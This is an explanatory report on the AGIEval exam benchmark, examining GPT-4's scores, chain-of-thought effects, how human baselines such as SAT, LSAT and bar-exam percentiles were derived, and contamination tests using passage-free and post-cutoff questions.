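The team tested three OpenAI models: Text-Davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which was then the strongest. They ran each model with and without solved examples, and with and without chain-of-thought prompting. For chain of thought without examples (zero-shot), they first gave the model the question followed by "Let's think step by step". They then gave it the question again, along with its own explanation, and asked for the answer.

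GPT-4's zero-shot scores on some of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | Answer only (%) | With chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT maths | 64.6 | 95.0 |
| GRE and GMAT maths | 40.6 | 73.2 |
| Contest maths | 35.7 | 47.7 |
| Gaokao English | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Gaokao physics | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 85.9 | 85.1 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 80.6 | 80.6 |
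| LSAT analytical reasoning | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| Lawyer exam, case analysis | 31.1 | 29.8 |
| Published average | 56.4 | 58.4 |

Zhong and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat the average test-taker on the SAT, the LSAT and the maths contests, although they had to estimate some of the human scores. They emphasised its scores of 95.0% on SAT maths and 92.5% on Gaokao English.

GPT-4's average score depends on which results are included and how they are weighted, and more than one choice is valid. The published average of 58.4% covers 21 rows of results rather than 20 because it includes a variant of SAT English without the reading passages. Leaving that row out gives 60.0%. Both figures weight every task equally, regardless of how many questions it has. Weighting every question equally instead lowers the average to about 54.5%, mainly because the lawyer exam supplies a quarter of the questions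 and GPT-4 got only about 31% of them right.

The separate scores are more informative, especially for the LSAT. Its analytical reasoning questions are puzzles about arrangements. In one, eight books must go on three shelves, with at least two on each and more on the bottom shelf than on the top. The top shelf must therefore hold exactly two books, and the questions ask for further deductions like this. GPT-4 got 34.4% of these questions right but more than 80% in each of the other two parts of the exam. The LSAT gives each applicant a single overall score, which is reasonable if people who are good at one part tend to be good at the others. GPT-4's combined score would have been about 71%, which would not have shown how poorly it did on analytical reasoning.

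The exams exposed a weakness that other tests had missed: a model could sound more capable than it was. Vicuna-13B, a free model from the same year, ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and its developers put its quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's. But on SAT maths with chain of thought, it scored 35.5%, while ChatGPT scored 70.9%.

### When writing out the working helped

Chain of thought raised GPT-4's score by about 30 points on SAT maths and on the GRE and GMAT questions, but it made no difference to LSAT logical reasoning and lowered the Gaokao Chinese score by nearly nine points. It also lowered ChatGPT's scores on Gaokao history and biology by about ten points each. For Text-Davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, even the average fell slightly, from 38.1% to 37.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes wrote misleading explanations and then followed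 them. This seems plausible, particularly for questions that depend on remembering a fact, where writing more gives the model more chances to make a mistake that leads it away from the right answer.

AGIEval also concludes that the effect of chain of thought depends on the language. The civil service questions are the best evidence, because the same questions exist in both languages. With chain of thought, GPT-4 went from 49.3% to 57.8% in English, but from 58.8% to 57.5% in Chinese. Another reading is that GPT-4 did worse on the translated questions without chain of thought, and about equally well on both versions with it. The evidence from maths is weaker. The paper describes chain of thought as harmful on the Chinese maths exam, but GPT-4 improved from 47.0% to 50.7% on the multiple-choice part and lost less than a point on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

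Some of the comparisons are also harder to interpret than they look. The team used the chat models through software that could produce reasoning steps unprompted, so the "answer only" scores may already include some working. On contest maths with chain of thought, adding solved examples reduced GPT-4's score from 47.7% to 25.3%. This drop is more likely to come from trouble following the format of the examples, which the team had noticed in chat models, particularly ChatGPT, than from worse mathematical ability.

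### Reading the wrong answers

Zhong and colleagues also examined ChatGPT's mistakes by hand to find out why it failed. They report taking 100 wrong answers from each task, along with ChatGPT's explanations. Some samples must have been smaller, since ChatGPT got only about 46 SAT English questions and about 48 Gaokao English questions wrong. Doctoral students and researchers with relevant expertise gave each answer separate scores of 1 or 0 for understanding the question, recalling the necessary knowledge, reasoning correctly and, where it applied, calculating correctly.

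ChatGPT usually understood the question. It often lacked knowledge in law, biology and physics, and it did worst overall on reasoning. In one LSAT puzzle, neither Ortega nor Paine could be on a team with Myers. ChatGPT rejected a team because it included both Ortega and Paine, even though Myers wasn't on it. In another puzzle, it treated "if Kayne, then Jaramillo" as essentially the same rule as "if Jaramillo, then Kayne", a mistake people also make. In biology, it switched halfway through an explanation from labelled amino acids to the molecules that carry them. It sometimes stated a wrong conclusion, then wrote reasoning that contradicted it.

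This is useful as a catalogue of errors, but the team examined only wrong answers, so the low marks for reasoning show where ChatGPT's failures came from and don't measure how well it reasoned in general. When a wrong answer shows no fault in understanding or knowledge, the error almost has to be in the reasoning or the calculation. The team also could not find out how many correct answers rested on bad reasoning.

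The categories also overlap. In one puzzle, ChatGPT knew that two people led sessions on the same day and concluded that if one of them led a morning session, so did the other. Zhong and colleagues classify this as a lack of common-sense knowledge about mornings and days, but it could just as well be a reasoning error. They don't report how often two annotators agreed.

### The questions that needed a human marker

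Zhong and colleagues left out every question that needs an expert marker, so anyone can run the whole benchmark cheaply and check someone else's result. Outsiders could not check the exam scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, because OpenAI had not released the questions and answers.

AGIEval leaves out essays and most other tasks in which a candidate has to decide what is worth saying. The paper criticises earlier benchmarks for missing the nuances of human thinking and decision-making, but it had to exclude the questions that test these most directly. It names better automatic scoring as a goal for future work.

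The gap is wider for some exams than for others. The paper describes the GMAT as including analytical writing and integrated reasoning, and suggests that it can help assess whether a model could support management decisions. But the only questions AGIEval includes from the GMAT and GRE are 254 maths problems, mostly algebraic word problems. The paper connects the civil service exam with policy-making and the delivery of public services, but AGIEval's questions from that exam are all logical reasoning problems. The benchmark is also text-only, so it can't test whether a model can read a map in geography or a circuit diagram in physics.

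AGIEval has decent content validity for a claim such as "this model can answer objective exam questions in Chinese and English". Its content validity is poor for claims about management or public administration, because it omits the relevant parts of the exams for those fields and of the jobs themselves.

### What admission exams are built to predict

AGIEval averages results from several kinds of exam, although a good result means something different in each. Law schools use admission exams, such as the LSAT, to predict how well applicants will do. Lawyer qualification exams test whether candidates already know enough law to practise. Maths contests are meant to find the best young problem-solvers.

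A forecast of this kind relies on many abilities that the exam never tests. Someone who does well on the LSAT can usually also remember last week's lecture, ask a teacher for help and keep working on an essay for a month. Nearly all applicants have these abilities to some extent, so testing them would not help a school choose between applicants, and examiners have little reason to do it. A model with a high score, however, may lack them.

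Admission exams also forecast how well people will do once they are taught. A law school wants to know who will learn the most in the next three years, whereas a firm that buys an AI model wants it to do legal work now. The lawyer exam is closer to the firm's need, but even new lawyers who pass it usually start out under supervision.

AGIEval scores might still predict a model's usefulness quite well, since developers who make a model better at exams probably make it better at other things too. But Zhong and colleagues did not compare the scores with any separate measure of the models' work. They base their case for real-world relevance on the source of the questions, which is good evidence for only a narrow range of uses, such as helping students prepare for the same exams, and even tutoring requires more than choosing the right answer.

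### Corrections to the data

Converting official exams into a benchmark can still introduce errors. The AGIEval team first corrected typing errors in 52 of the SAT English questions, a quarter of that task. It later released version 1.1, which fixed labelling problems, added 2023 Gaokao questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and ensured that every multiple-choice question had exactly one right answer.

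Because of the last change, scores on the Chinese half of version 1.1 are not comparable with the scores from 2023. In the original version, some questions from the lawyer exam and Gaokao physics had several right answers. If any combination of four options may be correct, there are 15 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time instead of 25%. This helps to explain why ChatGPT scored only about 20% on the lawyer exam, which would be worse than guessing on ordinary four-option questions. On version 1.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged between 62.3% and 71.9%, depending on the language and the prompting.

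### How developers use AGIEval now

Most AGIEval scores in technical reports from 2026 are for base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. Developers use the benchmark to check whether this first stage of training went well, a more modest purpose than measuring progress towards general intelligence.

Researchers also use AGIEval in different ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives zero-shot scores, while IBM's model card for Granite 4.1 gives scores with three solved examples in the prompt. The Granite scores rise from 54.3% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 69.2% for one with 30 billion. Other researchers use only the English half, or a few tasks from it. *Complete-muE* (2026), a study of how to train models efficiently, uses two LSAT tasks and SAT English and lists all three under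 reading comprehension. Zhong and colleagues present one of these tasks, LSAT logical reasoning, as a test of legal reasoning and analysis, so at least one of the two labels must be incomplete.

For very small models, the benchmark is too hard to be very useful. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compares six models, and the two smallest in one series scored 21.8% and 21.4% on the English half, about as well as guessing. The larger of the two scored four points higher on a corrected version of MMLU, so the two did differ in ability. Similarly, *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists a score of 24.5% for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

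AGIEval separates somewhat larger models well. In *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model family, scores on the English half range from 18.5% to 60.2%, with the same prompts and scoring for every model. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models with roughly 26 to 48 billion parameters, which score from 49.3% to 66.6%.

Those seven models rank very differently on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen3 came second on AGIEval but sixth on MMLU-Pro, and the rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.14, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the test setup rather than a difference in the abilities measured. The models saw five solved examples on AGIEval and none on MMLU-Pro, and base models often struggle to answer in the right form without examples. After Qwen3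 and the model that the report introduces received the same brief extra training, Qwen3's MMLU-Pro score rose from 45.2% to 77.4%, and the gap between the two models shrank from 23 points to less than three.

### Does it still separate the strongest models?

*DeepSeek-V4* reports base-model scores on AGIEval of 80.1% for an older model, 82.6% for V4-Flash and 83.1% for V4-Pro. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash. It leads V4-Flash by 25 points on a test of factual recall and by seven on a set of graduate-level questions, but by only half a point on AGIEval. If DeepSeek used all 8,062 questions, chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.4 points, so the half-point lead is hard to distinguish from no difference. V4-Pro's three-point lead over the older model is much more convincing.

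Progress at this level has also been slow. DeepSeek's model card for V3, an earlier model, lists a score of 79.6%, so the company has gained only 3.5 points since then.

This does not quite show that AGIEval is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues require the best models to score close to the ceiling as well as close together. A score of 83% could be well below the ceiling, or near it if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. To find out, experts would have to check the questions and answers, as other researchers have done for MMLU. Three models from one company are also too few to represent the leading models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, so the best models of the time may well have scored higher.

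Indirect evidence suggests that AGIEval leaves the best models little room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks are more often saturated, and AGIEval is now more than three years old. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement and how widely developers use them. It puts MMLU 126th and C-Eval, a Chinese test of academic subjects, 143rd, and AGIEval has much in common with both.

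Missing scores from developers are weaker evidence of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but warns that a company may also drop a benchmark because of cost or marketing. The direct way to find out whether AGIEval is saturated would be to run several current frontier models on version 1.1 with the same prompts, then have experts check the questions that all of them get wrong.

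## How exam scores are compared with human test-takers

Zhong and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 beat the average test-taker on three AGIEval exams relies on human scores from other sources, because they did not test any people on the benchmark themselves. They took the human scores for the maths contests, the civil service exam and the Chinese lawyer exam from the papers that introduced those datasets. For the other exams, they rescaled the scores of the average test-taker and the top 1% to a maximum of 100. They then compared these figures with the percentage of questions GPT-4 got right.

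### Scaled scores and right answers

The AGIEval paper gives an SAT average of 66 but does not show how scores were rescaled, so this reconstruction relies on published scores. According to the College Board's *SAT Program Results Show Increased Participation for the Class of 2022* (2022), the mean total that year was 1050 out of 1600, or 65.6%. The previous year's mean of 1060 also rounds to 66%.

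But the lowest possible SAT total is 400, because each of the two sections is scored from 200 to 800 (*The Persisting Racial Gap in Scores on the SAT College Entrance Examination*, Journal of Blacks in Higher Education). By the method above, that minimum score would count as 25%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the average score of 1050 is (1050 − 400)/1200, or 54%.

LSAT scores run from 120 to 180, according to *LSAT Scoring*, a guide from LSAC, the council that runs the exam. AGIEval's average of 56 fits a calculation that starts from the minimum score: (153.6 − 120)/60 = 56%. It cannot come from dividing by the maximum, because 56% of 180 is about 101, below the minimum. A score of 153.6 is also about right for an average test-taker, since just over half of all scores in LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* for 2023 to 2026 are below 154. The figure of 91 for the top 1% fits too, since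 it corresponds to a score of 174.6, and 99.2% of 2019–2020 scores are below 174 in a chart on the test-preparation site LawSchooli.

Zhong and colleagues therefore seem to have used a different method for each exam.

| Exam | Average score | Divided by the maximum | Measured from the minimum | AGIEval's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 1050 | 66% | 54% | 66% |
| LSAT | 153.6 | 85% | 56% | 56% |

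The choice makes little difference to the conclusion for the SAT, since subtracting the minimum would only widen GPT-4's lead, but it decides the result for the LSAT. GPT-4 got 80.6% in logical reasoning and 85.1% in reading comprehension. Both scores are well above the human average of 56% calculated by subtracting the minimum, but below the unrounded 85.3% calculated by dividing by the maximum. If the team had treated the LSAT as it apparently treated the SAT, GPT-4 would have been below the human average in all three parts.

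Neither method gives the percentage of questions that people answer correctly. LSAC converts the number of right answers into a scaled score so that different sittings can be compared, and one more right answer doesn't always raise the scaled score by the same amount. AGIEval also combines LSAT questions from sittings between 1991 and 2016, so no single conversion table would turn GPT-4's result into an LSAT score.

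The average LSAT test-taker answers about 58 of the 100 to 102 questions correctly, according to AdmissionsDean's *LSAT Scoring*, a guide for applicants. That is about 57%, very close to AGIEval's 56%. The match may be luck, or AGIEval's figure may have been based on the number of right answers from the start. Either way, GPT-4 got about 71% of all the LSAT questions right, so it probably beat the average test-taker on the exam as a whole. The SAT result probably holds too, because the average student would have to get more than 85% of the questions right to overturn it.

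The comparisons for individual sections are weaker. AGIEval uses 56% as the human average for all three parts of the LSAT, although people may find the arrangement puzzles harder than the reading questions. GPT-4 scored 34.4% on the puzzles, but without a separate human average for them, it is unclear how far behind the average applicant it was. AGIEval also uses the SAT average of 66% for both maths and English, and even for a version of the English test that omits the reading passages and that no student takes. The Gaokao has a separate human average for each subject, but those averages presumably include marks for essays and other written answers, which AGIEval leaves out.

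### The maths-contest baseline

The 40% that AGIEval gives as the human average for contest maths is one student's score. It comes from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), the source of AGIEval's contest problems. For what they called a rough comparison with people, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to do the calculations by hand.

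| Student | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent towards mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Had a perfect score on the AMC 10, a school contest | 18 |
| Won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

AGIEval reports the lowest score, 8 out of 20, as its human average of 40%, and the highest as its "top" score of 90%. A caption in the paper describes its human averages as those of all test-takers, which is wrong here, because the six students' mean was 72%. GPT-4 scored 47.7%, higher than the student who doesn't like mathematics but lower than the other five.

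Even for that one student, 20 problems are too few for a precise estimate. Someone who gets 8 out of 20 could plausibly have a long-run success rate from about 20% to 60%, so GPT-4's lead of less than eight points means little. The mean of 72% would also be a poor baseline, because the contests are for school pupils and two of the six students had exceptional contest records. The rules also held the students back, since the gold medallist's only mistakes were small arithmetic slips. The study therefore gives no reliable average for people who enter maths contests, so the claim that GPT-4 beat that average is unsupported.

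### The overall average

The table with these baselines also gives an overall human average of 67%, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's highest average in any of the four setups was 61.3%, with solved examples and chain of thought. GPT-4 beat the human figure on nine of the 20 tasks. The paper's abstract lists the SAT, the LSAT and the maths contests as the exams where GPT-4 beat the average person, and says it was weaker at complex reasoning and specialist knowledge. The abstract doesn't mention that GPT-4 scored below people overall.

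It would have been fairer to report that GPT-4 scored higher than the average test-taker on some exams and lower on more of them. The overall gap of nearly nine points is weak evidence that people did better, because the 67% combines rescaled exam results with figures from other papers, including the 40% from one student.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI avoided the problem of mixed units when it compared GPT-4 with aspiring lawyers. In March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam is marked out of 400, with half the marks for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

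This was at least a score on the exam's own scale, but a percentile also depends on whose scores are in the comparison. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the top-10% figure. OpenAI gave no source, and the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

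Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower on average, so GPT-4 looks better when compared with February test-takers than with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
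| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. The average total for first-time candidates is about 287.6, if they do as well on the written half as on multiple choice, but their spread is not public. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out the standard deviation from the pass rate in New York:

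σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of people who failed. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 34. GPT-4's score of 298 is 0.31 standard deviations above the average, which puts it ahead of 62% of first-time candidates. About 30% of those candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among the rest, GPT-4 is ahead of (62 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 46%. This is close to the 45th percentile in Martínez's results table. The abstract gives the 48th, which is the table's value for a score of 300.

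The 15th-percentile estimate for written work also assumes that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on that half. Martínez concedes this is implausible, since a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score. The true figure is probably a little higher, but still low.

The researchers who tested GPT-4 reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Nevertheless, the February group is hard to defend as representative of test-takers in general, and a comparison with practising lawyers makes sense only if it is limited to those who passed. Even then, a percentile above the pass mark is less informative about lawyers than it would be about LSAT applicants, because law schools reward a higher LSAT score, whereas most bar candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

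### How the essays were marked

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The written score is less certain because the original researchers, some of them lawyers, marked the essays themselves.

Official markers have a detailed marking guide for each question, train beforehand, and practise on 30 anonymous essays so that they mark to the same standard. The researchers instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. These came from people who had passed, but only the examining board knows their marks. The researchers also knew at first that they were marking GPT-4's work. They later gave samples to independent lawyers without saying who had written them, and the lawyers gave the same marks or higher. This is some reassurance about bias, but the lawyers apparently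 had no official marking guide either.

A small error in the written score would change GPT-4's percentile a lot. If the score should have been nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates, and to below the 5th among people who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed, since it was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

A model's percentile among the same test-takers can also depend on the prompt. In a further test, Martínez gave GPT-4 either a bare request to answer the question or detailed instructions with solved examples. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the bare request, which is the 70th percentile among July candidates, and 79.5% with the detailed instructions, which is the 95th.

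### What a sound baseline needs

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation and found three common faults: small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, summarizes the review this way. The contest-maths baseline in AGIEval has all three faults.

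Older benchmarks have similar faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human scores on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks came from only 100 questions each, while models answered the full test. On one of these tasks, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best of the five leading models scored 92.4% and people scored 89.0%. With 100 questions, chance could easily move the human score by six points either way, so the model's lead may not be real.

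The human baseline also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. On those six tasks, the human answer was the majority choice of five workers. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would then outperform each worker but still fall below the human baseline. On another SuperGLUE task, the researchers averaged individual scores instead, so the benchmark's overall human score combines majority-vote scores with individual ones.

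Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on others. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless work, which made the models look better. This is plausible, but they did not test it by paying similar people different amounts to answer the same questions.

The right level of expertise for a human baseline can be hard to judge in advance. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems from olympiad to research level, includes results for five teams of five people on 79 problems. One team was made up of researchers with doctorates, but a team of mathematics students with olympiad experience scored highest. If the organisers had recruited only researchers, they would have set the baseline too low.

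Human test-takers and models should also have the same time and tools, although it isn't always clear what counts as the same. Neither bar candidates nor GPT-4 had books during the exam, but GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of text, which Martínez compares to taking the exam with the books open. For practical work, researchers can at least give both sides the same equipment. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gave human experts the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems. The organisers also paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't represent a typical expert, and it would rise if more people tried each task.

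Researchers who borrow human results from an earlier study can rarely match all of these conditions. The appendix to *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, acknowledges that the pictures in one visual task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore probably score above the borrowed baseline on the new version, so the comparison makes the agents' results look too good. The organisers plan to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

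Readers can allow for such differences only if developers report them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

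### "Human performance" is not one number

Some critics object to using a single human score. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, point out that a model scoring 20% above the average person could be anywhere from slightly better than most people to better than nearly everyone, depending on how widely people's scores vary. They want benchmark developers to publish the full distribution of human scores, or at least results for two groups of different ability.

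Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's main example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Its developers reported that a human panel scored 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average person solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted. Even 66% may overstate how well the average person does, because participants had limited time, earned money for each correct answer and could skip puzzles that looked difficult. The 100% score shows that people can solve every puzzle, but Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault are right that it is a misleading baseline for one model working alone. They have a competing test, for which they admit they have very little human data.

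*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would replace the single score with a model's place in the distribution of human scores. Researchers would give models and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools, then report what percentage of the people each model outscores. That sample is sensible for claims about general mental abilities, but few of those adults could pass a bar exam, so outscoring most of them on one would be weak evidence of how a model compares with lawyers.

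Comparing a model with a distribution of human scores still requires choosing whose scores to include. In the bar exam dispute, GPT-4 moved from the 90th percentile to the 45th as the comparison group changed. The LSAT has a milder version of the same problem. In 2022, the median score was 153 among test-takers but about 156 among applicants to American law schools, counting each applicant's best score, according to LSD.Law's *LSAT score for applicants*. On AGIEval's scale, using the applicants' median would raise the human average from 55% to 60%.

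GPT-4's score is enough to establish whether it passed the bar exam, because the pass mark (270 in most states that use the exam) doesn't depend on who else takes it. But the claim that GPT-4 did better than most lawyers also depends on the comparison group.

Romero and colleagues propose using everyone in the world as a common reference group. They would rate a question's difficulty as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has a difficulty of 2. Nobody has given such tests to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to estimate p from a smaller group's results and a description of its members.

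The researchers checked the method by giving language models one subgroup's results, such as those of younger participants, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public reasoning test, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjusted TIMSS results were therefore a worse guide to which questions people find hard than the unadjusted ones. Estimating results for the whole world, including adults who have never taken a test like TIMSS, requires much more extrapolation.

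## Experiments that change or renew the questions

Even a good human baseline does not show how a model got its score. Researchers can investigate this by changing the questions or using new ones. A model that solves problems by reasoning should still solve them when the names are changed, or when they come from a week-old exam, but it should do no better than chance when a fact the reasoning needs is removed. A model that has memorised the answers should lose points when the wording changes and keep them when the fact is removed.

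Real results are seldom this clear, because a question may contain more clues than its author intended, and new questions may be harder than the old ones. AGIEval has an example of each problem.

### SAT reading questions without the passages

AGIEval's SAT English task has 206 questions about reading passages. Zhong and colleagues also gave the models these questions without the passages. Guessing would score 25%.

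| Test setup | GPT-4, with passages (%) | GPT-4, without (%) | ChatGPT, without (%) | Text-Davinci-003, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.8 | 51.0 | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| Chain of thought | 85.9 | 25.2 | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| Solved examples | 88.8 | 63.6 | 53.9 | 48.1 |
| Solved examples and chain of thought | 85.9 | 62.6 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

GPT-4's score of 51.0% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it clearly did better than guessing. With solved examples, it scored 63.6%, which is what we would expect from someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest.

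Memorization could explain this, since the questions came from public websites. But *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students also scored well above chance without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that are usually hard were also hard without the passages.

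Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered questions without the passages. Most often, students looked for answers consistent with the other questions or worked out the missing passage's theme from the whole set. Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson compared 350 of these students with 10,000 who had the passages. The gaps on individual questions reached 21 percentage points. Since the 350 were verbally able students, the comparison probably understates how much the passages help.

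Katz and colleagues concluded from this that the SAT reading task largely measures things other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disagreed in 1994, and Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the revised test, also found scores far above chance and judged more than 60% of the questions flawed. Still, someone who can work out what a missing passage said is probably a good reader, so a question that can be answered without the passage is not always a bad one.

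The students are very unlikely to have memorised the answer key, so clues and general knowledge are enough for a test-taker to score well above 25%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on them. Models answered the questions one at a time, which made it harder to compare questions as the students did. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any student had read, and that text may have covered the subject of a passage or even included the book it came from.

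Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, devised a separate test for memorization. They gave models a question with the correct answer printed four times, as options A, B, C and D, and asked for the letter. Only a model that has memorized the letter can beat guessing. They applied the test to models that had scored well when shown only the answer options, and found that memorization could not explain those scores. The same test would work on the SAT questions, although it would miss a model that has memorized the words of an answer but not its letter.

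### Why GPT-4 fell to 25%

GPT-4 scored 25.2% with chain of thought, probably because it often gave no answer, as the passage was missing. If it answered half the questions and got half of those right, it would score 25%, the same as pure guessing. Guessing is a less likely explanation because the two weaker models did not get worse when they wrote out their working, and GPT-4 scored 62.6% when it also had solved examples.

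Newer models sometimes do something similar. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, researchers removed the pictures from questions that needed them. GPT-5 models sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing, which the scoring rule counted as wrong. This makes refusal a possible explanation for GPT-4's fall, but it happened in too small a fraction of cases to show that refusal accounts for a fall that large. Zhong and colleagues published the outputs of the models they tested, so anyone can check how often GPT-4 refused.

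If GPT-4 did refuse, it received its lowest score for its most sensible behaviour. A better test would let the model report that something is missing. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) replaced pictures with random noise and included "none of the above" among the options. Models chose it 54% of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 13% to 91%. A test that counted every refusal as a mistake would not show these differences.

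### Gaokao questions newer than the model

Zhong and colleagues also used the questions' dates to check for contamination. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have contained the Gaokao questions from 2022. On multiple-choice maths, GPT-4 got 47.0% of all 351 questions right but only 29.8% of the 47 from 2022. In chemistry, it got 51.7% of all 207 questions right and 42.2% of the 64 from 2022.

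These comparisons understate the gap because the full sets include the new questions. One can calculate the number of right answers from the published percentages and then exclude the new questions.

| Subject | Older questions | 2022 questions | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 151 of 304 (49.7%) | 14 of 47 (29.8%) | 19.9 (5 to 32) |
| Maths, fill-in-the-blank | 18 of 93 (19.4%) | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 15.4 (−2 to 25) |
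| Chemistry | 80 of 143 (55.9%) | 27 of 64 (42.2%) | 13.8 (−1 to 28) |
| Geography | 126 of 162 (77.8%) | 27 of 37 (73.0%) | 4.8 (−9 to 22) |
| Biology | 114 of 152 (75.0%) | 45 of 58 (77.6%) | −2.6 (−14 to 11) |

Only the interval for multiple-choice maths excludes zero. Physics had just five new questions, too few to be useful. But across all six sets, GPT-4 got 116 of the 236 new questions right, and it would have got about 138 if it had done as well on them as on the old ones. The shortfall is about nine percentage points, give or take six or seven, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Zhong and colleagues call the drop minor outside mathematics, which is fair for geography and biology but understates the drop in chemistry.

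The 2022 papers may have been harder, especially in maths. The subjects in which GPT-4 did worse don't settle this, because memory could produce the same pattern. Memory helps most on problems that a model can't solve any other way, so it would have helped less in biology, most of which GPT-4 already knew.

Human results would help. Suppose that a model's score falls from M₁ on the old paper to M₂ on the new one, while candidates' average falls from H₁ to H₂. The part of the model's fall that a harder paper does not explain is then roughly

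(M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

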